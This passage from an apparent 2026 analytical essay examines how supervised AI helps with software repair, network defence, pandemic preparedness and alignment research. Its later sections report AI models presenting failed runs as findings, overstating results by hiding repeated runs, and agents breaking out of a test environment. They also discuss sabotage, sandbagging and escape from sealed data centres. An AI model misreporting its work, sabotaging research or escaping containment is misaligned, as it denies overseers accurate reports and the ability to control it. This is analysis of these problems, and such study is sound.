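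These totals combine seven systems, so any single system would have done less well. The organizers also knew which flaws they had planted, which made it easier to judge whether a repair worked. The maintainers of a real program have to decide whether a change breaks something its users rely on.

Like the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, these systems worked unattended but count as supervised AI because they could not install anything on other people's computers. The teams reported the real flaws to the maintainers, who could accept or reject the repairs. When a repair takes 45 minutes, an approval that takes a day becomes the longer step, but both are much shorter than the two months that installation takes.

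### What early access gave defenders in 2026

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview, is the largest attempt so far to use a lead in AI for prevention. Its early count was 10,000 flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 by October, and that Anthropic was giving more vetted security teams access to its models with reduced safeguards.

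Far fewer repairs are visible. In May, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 open-source projects and 97 known repairs, according to Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details that might explain why. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings and 217 repairs in the public record by November. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 repairs since September.

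The count of 217 is too low as a measure of the whole project because the record covers only the flaws Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). A flaw that a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly repairs in its own product does not appear in it. Other evidence suggests that repairs have sped up a great deal. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a November speech that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

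Open-source software, though, does have a shortage of people. Anthropic said in May that the bottleneck was the human capacity to sort the findings, report them, and design and distribute repairs. Many maintainers are volunteers, and even rejecting a report takes work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

So the one-day approval time in the earlier example is optimistic when AI produces findings faster than people can read them. Suppose a project's maintainers can approve 20 repairs a week and AI sends them 100 a week. After ten weeks, 800 repairs are waiting, and a new one will wait 40 weeks. This delay can be the biggest drawback of supervision in prevention.

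Autonomy would clear the queue, but it would also bring back the risk of a faulty update on millions of machines, and anyone who corrupted the AI could get into all of them. A less drastic remedy is for the AI to send a demonstration of the flaw and a tested repair with each report, work that DARPA's scoring rewarded. The AI can also rank the reports so maintainers see the worst flaws first, and governments or large companies can pay for more maintainers.

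Deadlines are another remedy, but they can expose computers that haven't been repaired. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not anyone has fixed it. Mirko Zorz (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that the limit will fall to 30 days in 2028. In the 64-day example, every computer would be repaired before a 90-day deadline, but more than half would still be unrepaired at a 30-day deadline.

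It is too early to say how much the head start helped. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was reporting a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers ran security-testing software on cheap open models and exploited no new weaknesses, which suggests most victims had not done some protective work that people already knew how to do.

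### What verified software could settle

Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of a precisely stated kind, which repairing flaws one at a time can't do. Programmers write down exactly what the program must do, then prove mathematically that its code does so for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some. Each proof permanently rules out attacks that rely on that kind of flaw, however capable the attacker's AI is.

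The main obstacle to proving software correct has been the labor involved. In 2009, researchers completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including time spent building tools. At that rate, hardly anyone would verify a web browser. But a model translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and checked it in 17 hours, so tool AI may soon do most of this work.

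As with any Lean proof, somebody still has to state the right property. A program proven to open a file only for a person who enters the correct password will still open it for a thief who has stolen the password. Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed that many common processors leak secrets through small differences in timing, which a proof about the code alone would have missed. A verified program protects only those who install it, so the 60 days in the example remain, along with the old software that nobody has replaced.

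### How a hardened network fell

In December 2026, AISI published a test of how far an AI attacker can get in a well-built network that nobody is guarding. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy, the simulated network of a company that does sensitive research and the hardest such network AISI has built. It took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. Its protections included separate domains for office work, management and research, a dedicated computer for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic (Zeljka Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Each model started on a computer attached to the network, without a user account, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's administrator.

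OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to get through a much smaller and weaker network, though AISI recorded only 3 successes in 10 attempts.

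Several conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, was monitoring the network or responding to attacks. A misconfigured router also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, letting them disguise their connections as internal and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that guards passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. The systems also lacked the patches issued from September onward.

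Verifying the router's software might not have caught the problem, because the software may have followed its settings exactly and the settings were wrong. A proof could also cover the settings, but only if somebody first wrote down which machines should be able to reach which others.

Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence about prevention without response, but much weaker evidence about networks that people are defending. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, had found that the model's attacks failed against fully hardened targets. Irregular also tested evasion, or avoiding detection, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51. The two models performed completely differently on Zero Energy, where nobody was watching the network and attackers didn't need to hide. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, therefore seems to be much better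 at breaking in but no better at hiding.

The attacks were also slow enough for people to respond. A 30-minute approval takes up about 3 percent of a 15-hour attack. The manager in the earlier example would have had plenty of time if somebody had noticed the intruder.

Often nobody notices an intrusion. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sent testers to break into the networks of two critical infrastructure operators. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that they gained control of a central part of the network at both, and only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion. At the other, faster approval from a manager wouldn't have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to respond to. An AI that reads activity records and alerts people could help a great deal there without any power to act.

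Defenders can also attack their own systems first. If $168 buys a serious attempt to break into a well-built network, a company can pay for one every month and fix the weaknesses it finds. AISI tried something similar on a test copy of its own research platform. In two weeks, its staff used leading models to find and fix several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

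### Actions that people approve in advance

When an attack is too fast for anyone to approve each response, defenders can rely on narrow rules that people approved beforehand, like the one for Anthropic's filter. Banks have used such rules for years. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) notes that banks' models flag fraudulent transactions within milliseconds. Nobody reviews an automatic block on a suspicious payment first, but the bank chose the rule, the block affects one payment, and the customer can phone to have it lifted.

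Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how often the alarm is right and what a mistake costs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, H the loss that acting prevents if it is, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting automatically pays when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + H).

Suppose that disconnecting a laptop costs $100 in lost work if the alarm is false and saves $50,000 if the attack is real. Disconnecting it after every alarm saves money on average if more than about 0.2 percent of alarms are genuine. Shutting down a hospital's whole network might cost $5 million if the alarm is false and save $20 million if it is real. Doing that after every alarm saves money on average only if more than 20 percent of alarms are genuine, and the danger to patients would justify a much stricter standard than money alone.

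Even a 0.2 percent share of genuine alarms can be hard to reach. A company might have a million logins a day, one of them by an intruder. A detector that catches the intruder but wrongly flags one honest login in a thousand raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Only about 0.1 percent of its alarms are genuine, too few to justify disconnecting laptops automatically. If a better detector wrongly flags only one in ten thousand, about 1 percent of its alarms are genuine, which easily justifies automatic disconnection. Better AI can thus widen the range of safe automatic responses without being given more authority.

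Attackers will try to exploit such rules. Someone who learns what sets off the alarm can keep triggering it until the company has disconnected all its staff. To limit this, defenders can cap the number of machines the system may disconnect in an hour and have it reconnect them automatically unless a person confirms the alarm.

Preauthorization still leaves defenders at a disadvantage. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defender's mistake hurts the defender's own employer, whereas an attacker loses little if their AI crashes a stranger's server. People can also approve in advance only the responses they have thought of, so a new kind of attack that lasts 20 minutes and calls for an unusual response would beat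 a supervised defender. Preventive measures, such as keeping backups offline or making sure that a water plant can run by hand, can make such an attack less harmful.

### Protection against pandemics

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates biology as strongly favoring offense at present, though it calls its ratings speculative. Offense has the advantage because a pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine.

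Defenders can first intervene when someone orders DNA for building a pathogen. Nouri describes a model inside the production process that compares each requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments and halts production if it finds toxin genes or unusual combinations. A halted order is easy to resume, so the model can halt it automatically and a biologist can review it the next morning. Screening fails if the customer can find another supplier that doesn't screen, however capable the model is.

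If someone releases a pathogen anyway, early detection lets people start fighting the outbreak while it is smaller. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travelers and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. AI can help recognize an engineered sequence among billions of harmless ones. If infections double every 4 days, detecting the outbreak 12 days earlier means detecting it with one-eighth as many infections. But that advantage is lost if health officials then take 12 days to decide that the alarm is real. Collecting the samples also requires pumps, couriers and a steady budget.

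Air cleaning works against almost any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified, so people can install it years ahead. Filters remove particles from the air, and ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of viruses and bacteria. Suppose each infected person would infect R₀ others without protection. If air cleaning prevents a share e of the infections in the places that have it, and those places account for a share a of all infections, the number falls to

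R = R₀(1 − ae).

An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. In an outbreak with an R₀ of 3, equipment might prevent 80 percent of infections wherever it is installed. If builders install it in places that account for 10 percent of infections, R falls to 2.76. If AI then helps engineers raise the equipment's effectiveness to 95 percent, R falls only to about 2.72. If builders instead install the original equipment in places that account for 85 percent of infections, R falls to 0.96 and the outbreak dies out. The formula is simplified, since people who avoid infection at school may catch the disease at home, but it shows why adoption matters much more here than a better design.

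Protective equipment has the same limitation. A well-fitting respirator stops most particles whatever they contain, and making one requires no new discovery. Giving 10 million essential workers one disposable respirator a day for six months would take about 1.8 billion respirators. With reusable masks and replaceable filters, the same workers would need only 10 million masks, which a government could buy and store before an outbreak. In early 2020, hospitals ran short of masks because factories could not make enough and stockpiles were too small.

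Even for vaccines, where one would expect AI's scientific ability to help most, an AI that produced designs instantly would have saved only two days on Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

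Vaccine design could take years for a disease harder to vaccinate against than COVID-19, and AI might make a large difference in such cases. It could also help predict which candidates will fail, plan production, or design vaccines that cover a whole family of viruses before any of them causes an outbreak. But trials have to wait for people's immune systems to react, and factories take time to build. Governments can shorten both delays by keeping factories ready and agreeing on trial procedures beforehand.

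None of this work requires an AI that acts without approval. Epidemics develop over days and weeks, so a person can nearly always decide in time. In biology, supervised AI is therefore almost as useful as autonomous AI would be, but neither can make up for a failure to build the factories and install the equipment.

### Why prevention matters most for the worst losses

A mathematical study of banks reaches a similar conclusion. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, model a financial system in which many firms let AI agents take consequential actions. They calculate the expected harm from one agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the damage spreads. In their model, both attackers and defenders use AI, and defenders can reduce the worst losses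 through prevention, such as removing an agent's ability to take the dangerous action, but not through detection.

Many firms may build their agents on the same underlying model, so a single flaw could make them all fail together. Suppose 50 banks each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 happen together is practically zero. If one flaw in a shared model causes them, the chance is 1 percent, and it would still be 1 percent with 500 banks. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents cannot reduce the risk below the level set by this kind of shared flaw.

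Detection also leads to an arms race, in which defenders have to keep improving their detectors as attackers' AI improves. Removing an ability from an AI agent keeps working against better attackers. If no agent at a bank can send more than a million dollars to a new account, even a cleverer attacker who takes over an agent can't do so. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, firms spend too little on such measures because much of the benefit goes to other firms, which they take as a reason for regulation.

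Nagaraj and Lee's result depends heavily on their assumption that no review can intercept an irreversible action, which guarantees that detection fails against irreversible harm. Real institutions can sometimes make an action reversible for long enough to review it. If a bank holds every large payment for an hour, a detector can stop the payment during that hour. The numbers in the study are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting the model to real data as its central open problem.

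The point about shared models also applies to defenders' own AI. If every hospital used the same model to guard its network, an attacker who found one way to fool it could get past it at all of them. Using several different models would cost more and leave some hospitals slightly less protected on an ordinary day, but the same trick would be less likely to work everywhere.

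## Doing safety research with supervised AI

Repaired software and clean air limit the harm a dangerous AI system can do, while alignment research tries to make the system itself safe. Few people do this work. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, roughly 600 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks in 2025. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, these researchers will probably need AI's help to keep up.

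In 2023, OpenAI set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team has since broken up, but Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, now leads alignment research at Anthropic and still favors the idea. Leike doesn't think anyone is ready to align AI smarter than people. He thinks it would be much easier to build AI that matches human alignment researchers and that people can trust to do the work well. That AI could then work on how to align smarter AI.

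Carlsmith uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" for an AI that safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that does its job. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than aligning a superintelligence, so anyone who could align a superintelligence unaided could also build an MVP and use it to speed up the remaining research. People who could never align a superintelligence by themselves might still be able to build an alignment MVP.

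The MVP doesn't have to be autonomous. People can evaluate the research as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem. Carlsmith distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute to the quality or safety of the research. How well this supervision works depends on how well people can tell sound research from unsound.

### How people can check a result

Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it, not by the skill it took to produce. He calls research conceptual if people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't fit this definition because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

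| Checked by | Example from AI safety | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Does training a model to write insecure code make it behave badly elsewhere? | Whether the experiment was sound and what the result means |
| Formal proof | Can a program send data outside its own computer? | Whether the theorem covers the danger they care about |
| Judgment | Does a plan for controlling superhuman AI overlook some danger? | Nearly everything |

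A lot of alignment research is experimental. The question about insecure code comes from a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who found that such training does make models notably misaligned. Experimenters have better access to an AI model than a neuroscientist has to a brain. They can copy it, change one thing, run it again within hours and look at any part of its internal activity. Carlsmith therefore expects experimental alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology. It is still harder to evaluate than work that aims to improve a single score, which is common in research on making AI more capable.

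Judgment has a weaker record. Philosophers and political thinkers have disagreed about some questions for centuries, with no way to check who is right. In AI safety, people rely on judgment to identify new dangers, choose an overall strategy, or decide whether test results make a convincing case that a system is safe. Some questions become testable later. For example, researchers discussed AI that deceives its trainers in purely theoretical terms for years before they had models they could use to study it.

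### From checkable research to the rest

Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable research first and devoting much of it to better ways of evaluating everything else. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP this way without major conceptual advances. He compares building one to building an AI that does physics, which doesn't require its builders to do much physics themselves.

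Automated researchers could test methods that help people evaluate work beyond their own expertise, known as scalable oversight. To test one such method, experimenters have one AI argue for the true answer to a question and another argue for a false one, then check whether an uninformed judge picks the true answer. In a harder test, experimenters would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce those results with the model's help. If the physicists fail, the method probably won't let anyone evaluate research that is beyond all human experts.

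They could also study the AI that produces the research. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2, which gives some evidence of how well it will do on difficulty 3. Similarly, a detective finds a detailed, consistent alibi more convincing if the suspect isn't clever enough to have invented it.

The weak point is the last step, from questions people can grade to questions they can't. Philosophy, for example, has no set of known answers to test a method against. Carlsmith suggests substitutes such as planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to see whether people with AI help can find them, or asking a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. A method could pass all these tests and still fail on a safety case for a system unlike any earlier one, though people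 would at least know how often it had worked before.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The best example in 2026 of research that people could trust without trusting the researcher came from mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

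The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without sleeping. Lean's users certified it the next day, after several independent checks. They had to read only the few lines that state the theorem, and they had to trust only the small program at the core of Lean that checks each step, rather than Alpöge or Claude.

Computer-checked proofs also showed that experts were wrong. In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long. Computer scientists had relied on it for many other results, which then lost their support. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers knew the result was right before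 they understood it well. A safety argument that relied on a similar shared assumption could fail just as suddenly.

Writing such proofs also takes less labor than it used to. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 2024, with five years of funding. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 formalized the proof in 30 hours.

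### What a theorem can settle about AI

Before a computer can check a proof that an AI is safe, someone has to write down what safety means. Mathematicians have agreed for more than 160 years on what the Riemann hypothesis says, but nobody has an agreed formula for "this AI will not deceive the people who use it". Checking the proof also doesn't test whether the definition of safety is right.

The owners of an AI in a sealed data center might prove that their software lets nothing out except written reports. The proof would rule out a whole class of escapes, however clever the AI was. But the AI could still cause harm if a report persuaded an engineer to build something dangerous, even though the proof was correct.

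AI models that recognize images present a similar problem. For small models, researchers can prove that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to, say, 1 percent won't alter the answer. But they really want the model to call something a stop sign whenever a careful person would, and no formula captures that. Large models are also harder to prove things about, because a proof has to cover what billions of numbers do together on every possible input.

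So proofs are most useful for the ordinary software around an AI, such as the programs that isolate it, record its actions or control access to its weights. Proofs can also establish conditional results, such as Bengio and colleagues' bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor, but people still have to test the assumptions by experiment.

AI could help with the definitions too. One model could propose a formal statement of a safety property, and others could search for harmful behavior that the statement allows. People can usually recognize such a loophole. But if the search finds none, they don't know whether the definition is good or the models missed a loophole.

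### How models do on ordinary research

Most research has no proof checker, and AI is less impressive at that kind of work. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The score was the share of an employee's requirements that the output met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

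Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports the November results, which include newer models. Human graders gave Fable 5.2 an average of 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault if people want to use them as reviewers.

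An AI that scores 82 percent may have missed the important requirements, so its score doesn't measure how much of the job is done. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same mistake would make a dangerous model look harmless.

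Epoch AI's standard is only one organization's, and the models are improving fast. Epoch has already dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

AI helps more when researchers have one number to improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. Faster training scripts are also at least as useful for building more capable AI as for making it safe.

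### Where untested ideas pile up

When AI speeds up one stage of research, work can pile up at the next. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average the scientists thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking.

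These are scientists' own estimates, and Google sells AI. A longer list of hypotheses may also be an advantage if researchers can choose the best ones from it. Still, the pattern fits simple arithmetic. If checking takes a share c of the time a project needs and AI makes everything else k times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (c + (1 − c)/k).

With c at 30 percent and k at 10, S is about 2.7. Even if AI did the rest instantly, S would reach only about 3.3. With k still at 10, halving the time for checking would raise S to about 4.5. A supervised research program therefore gains more from faster checking than from more ideas. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists here because many alignment experiments run at the speed of a computer.

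### Wrong work that looks right

Checking takes even longer if the AI presents its failures as successes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch AI test, in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a method for training language models. The target was a method recently published by human researchers that neither model had seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol's best result achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after the testers adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

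Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores vary randomly around the baseline with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the baseline. Both models' working notes show that they recognized the problem, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

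Training may encourage this. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages a model from pointing out problems in its own work, since it would lose points for them. Having another AI review the result is only a partial remedy. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested systems that take research from first idea to finished paper, concludes that its automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". A further review that also examined the material behind the papers found three kinds of failure.

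Suppose an AI produces 100 results, of which 20 are sound. A reviewer who accepts 95 percent of the sound results and catches 90 percent of the unsound ones will pass 19 sound results and 8 unsound ones, so about 30 percent of the accepted results are wrong. If a second team with the same accuracy independently repeats each accepted experiment, that share falls to about 4 percent. It stays near 30 percent if the second team misses the same errors as the reviewer.

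Carlsmith replies that such errors also hinder research on more capable AI, new medicines and business strategy, so companies have strong commercial reasons to reduce them. This is a good reply up to a point. A company can try again after an error ruins a training run, but a catastrophe might be the first sign of an error in the argument that a powerful system is safe.

Research that people can check by experiment may still go unchecked for a long time. Transformer describes a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear evidence of fraud and helped shape the field for nearly two decades. An automated research program could build on a false result far faster. Its supervisors would have to pay for repeat experiments from the start, especially for results that many later projects will use.

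### Deliberate sabotage

An AI with its own aims might deliberately corrupt safety research, or hold back good ideas while appearing to do its best (sandbagging). Transformer mentions cases in which models misled their trainers or tried to sabotage safety research. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that models at the time were probably not pursuing hidden long-term plans, but he takes the possibility seriously for later models.

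Scientific reviewers assume that most mistakes are honest. A manager who checks code for ordinary bugs may miss one that an employee has worked hard to hide. Reviewers of a possibly hostile AI therefore have to meet a higher standard. They also can't rely on its behavior in easier tests, since it might have behaved well to win their trust.

An AI sabotaging research is more likely to be caught if it has to plant many flaws. If reviewers have a 10 percent chance of spotting each flaw, they have a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one out of 50. But if one flaw in the right place is enough, they will miss it nine times in ten. People should therefore avoid designs in which everything depends on a single piece of AI-written work. They also need to decide beforehand how they will respond to a suspicious flaw, because a company in a hurry may be tempted to call it an honest mistake.

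Carlsmith sees several ways around the problem. Much alignment research consists of limited tasks, which may not require an AI that has long-term goals or knows much about its own situation. If hidden aims do arise, researchers may be able to detect them through experiments and learn how to prevent them. As a last resort, people could use an AI they suspect of having such aims, but only for work they can check very thoroughly and only while it has no other way to do harm. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would first look for a different plan, such as slowing AI development. If people do try it, he thinks they should use the AI mainly to find out how to stop depending on suspect systems.

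Sandbagging is harder to catch because reviewers can't inspect work that an AI never handed in. Checkable tasks help here too, because if trainers can recognize and reward better research, an AI that holds back scores lower and training pushes it toward doing its best. This doesn't help with conceptual questions, where trainers might not recognize the better answer.

### AI that becomes useful too late

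AI may become dangerous before it is much use for alignment research. Transformer calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people would have to align such an AI before they could safely ask for its help. Carlsmith expects any AI capable of taking control to also be capable of excellent alignment research. If so, somebody will probably have an AI that can do this research for at least some time before humans lose control, but that time could be very short.

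The events of 2026 somewhat support this worry. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked other companies, but no model that year could do a research organization's work to the standard expected of its employees. Hacking gives quicker, clearer feedback than most research does.

AI can help with safety research well before it matches the best researchers, though. Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton describe four levels of automated alignment research. At the lowest, people write the overall procedure and AI carries out parts of it. Current models already write code for experiments, run them and plot the results. None of this requires broad access to the outside world, and people can inspect each piece. But this help may be too little if AI companies automate the rest of their research much faster.

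Connor Leahy and colleagues argue in *The Compendium* (2024) that human-led progress has to come first. Their position is strongest for conceptual work, because people who don't know what a solution would look like can't recognize one when an AI offers it. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work for a model to learn from and few experts to grade its output.

Carlsmith's plan also needs some human progress, but less of it. People have to design the first experiments, decide what counts as good research and set the level of trust an AI must earn before it does more. They haven't yet set that level. The alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public test of whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no agreement on what would be enough. Until such a test exists, a company that claims its AI is ready will be relying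 on its own judgment under commercial pressure.

### Making people smarter first

The MIRI leaders propose halting AI development and leaving alignment to enhanced people. One attraction of this plan is that an enhanced person starts with human values, whereas the developers of an AI that does research have to instill suitable values and then find out whether they succeeded.

Researchers enhanced through brain-computer interfaces or biological changes would still have biological brains, which are slow and which nobody can copy. Whole brain emulation would scan a person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. An emulated scientist might think many times faster than a living one, and a laboratory could run several copies. Carlsmith knows of no other form of human enhancement that avoids biology's limits on speed and numbers.

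No one can yet emulate a human brain. Supervised AI might help develop the technology, since much of the work is scanning tissue and testing models of brain cells, and people can check those models by experiment. But researchers would also have to find out whether an emulation still had the original person's judgment and character after running for years at high speed. They would be experimenting on what may be a conscious mind, which raises ethical questions that AI safety research mostly doesn't.

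The greatest difficulty is how long the plan would take. With the constant yearly hazard of 5 percent from the earlier example, there is a 64 percent chance of catastrophe before a 20-year project delivers anything. The plan therefore depends almost entirely on the halt. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement but thinks it unwise to count on it, for much the same reason. If a halt held for decades, enhancement would look much better, and so would ordinary research by people without enhancement.

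### Research that helps attackers

An AI that is good at research can also find new attacks. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption based on problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because they expect future quantum computers to break older methods. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The proofs were written in Lean, a proof checker that works equally well for attacks and defenses.

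The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps grows much more slowly than exponentially. For a problem of size n = 1,000, an exponential count such as 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹ steps, while a quasi-polynomial count such as n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two lattice-based standards the US government has adopted. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organizations to continue moving to the new standards.

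Human supervision had some value here because people decided what to publish, and outside experts could assess it before anyone had a working attack. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to other cryptographic weaknesses they had found. Because competitors are only months behind, the restrictions probably give defenders a head start of months, but replacing encryption across the world's computers takes years.

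## Verified agreements to slow or stop dangerous development

Governments could agree to stop dangerous AI development, each limiting it on its own territory and letting the others verify that it does. This strategy needs less from AI than any other, because governments can verify and enforce the limits mostly with inspectors, sales records and laws. But governments have to do far more themselves, including settling on limits, revealing where their chips are and acting when somebody cheats.

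The agreement also has to cover nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but no one else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### Finding the chips

Verification starts with chips because training a leading model takes thousands of them, and they are expensive and hard to make. According to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new chip and follow it to its buyer.

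Chips already in use take more work to find. The largest data centers are hard to hide because they need the output of whole power plants, and investigators can trace many of the remaining chips through manufacturers' customer records. According to Alexander in *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project thinks the United States and China could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. Scher and colleagues would also use whistleblower tips, power consumption data and short-notice inspections.

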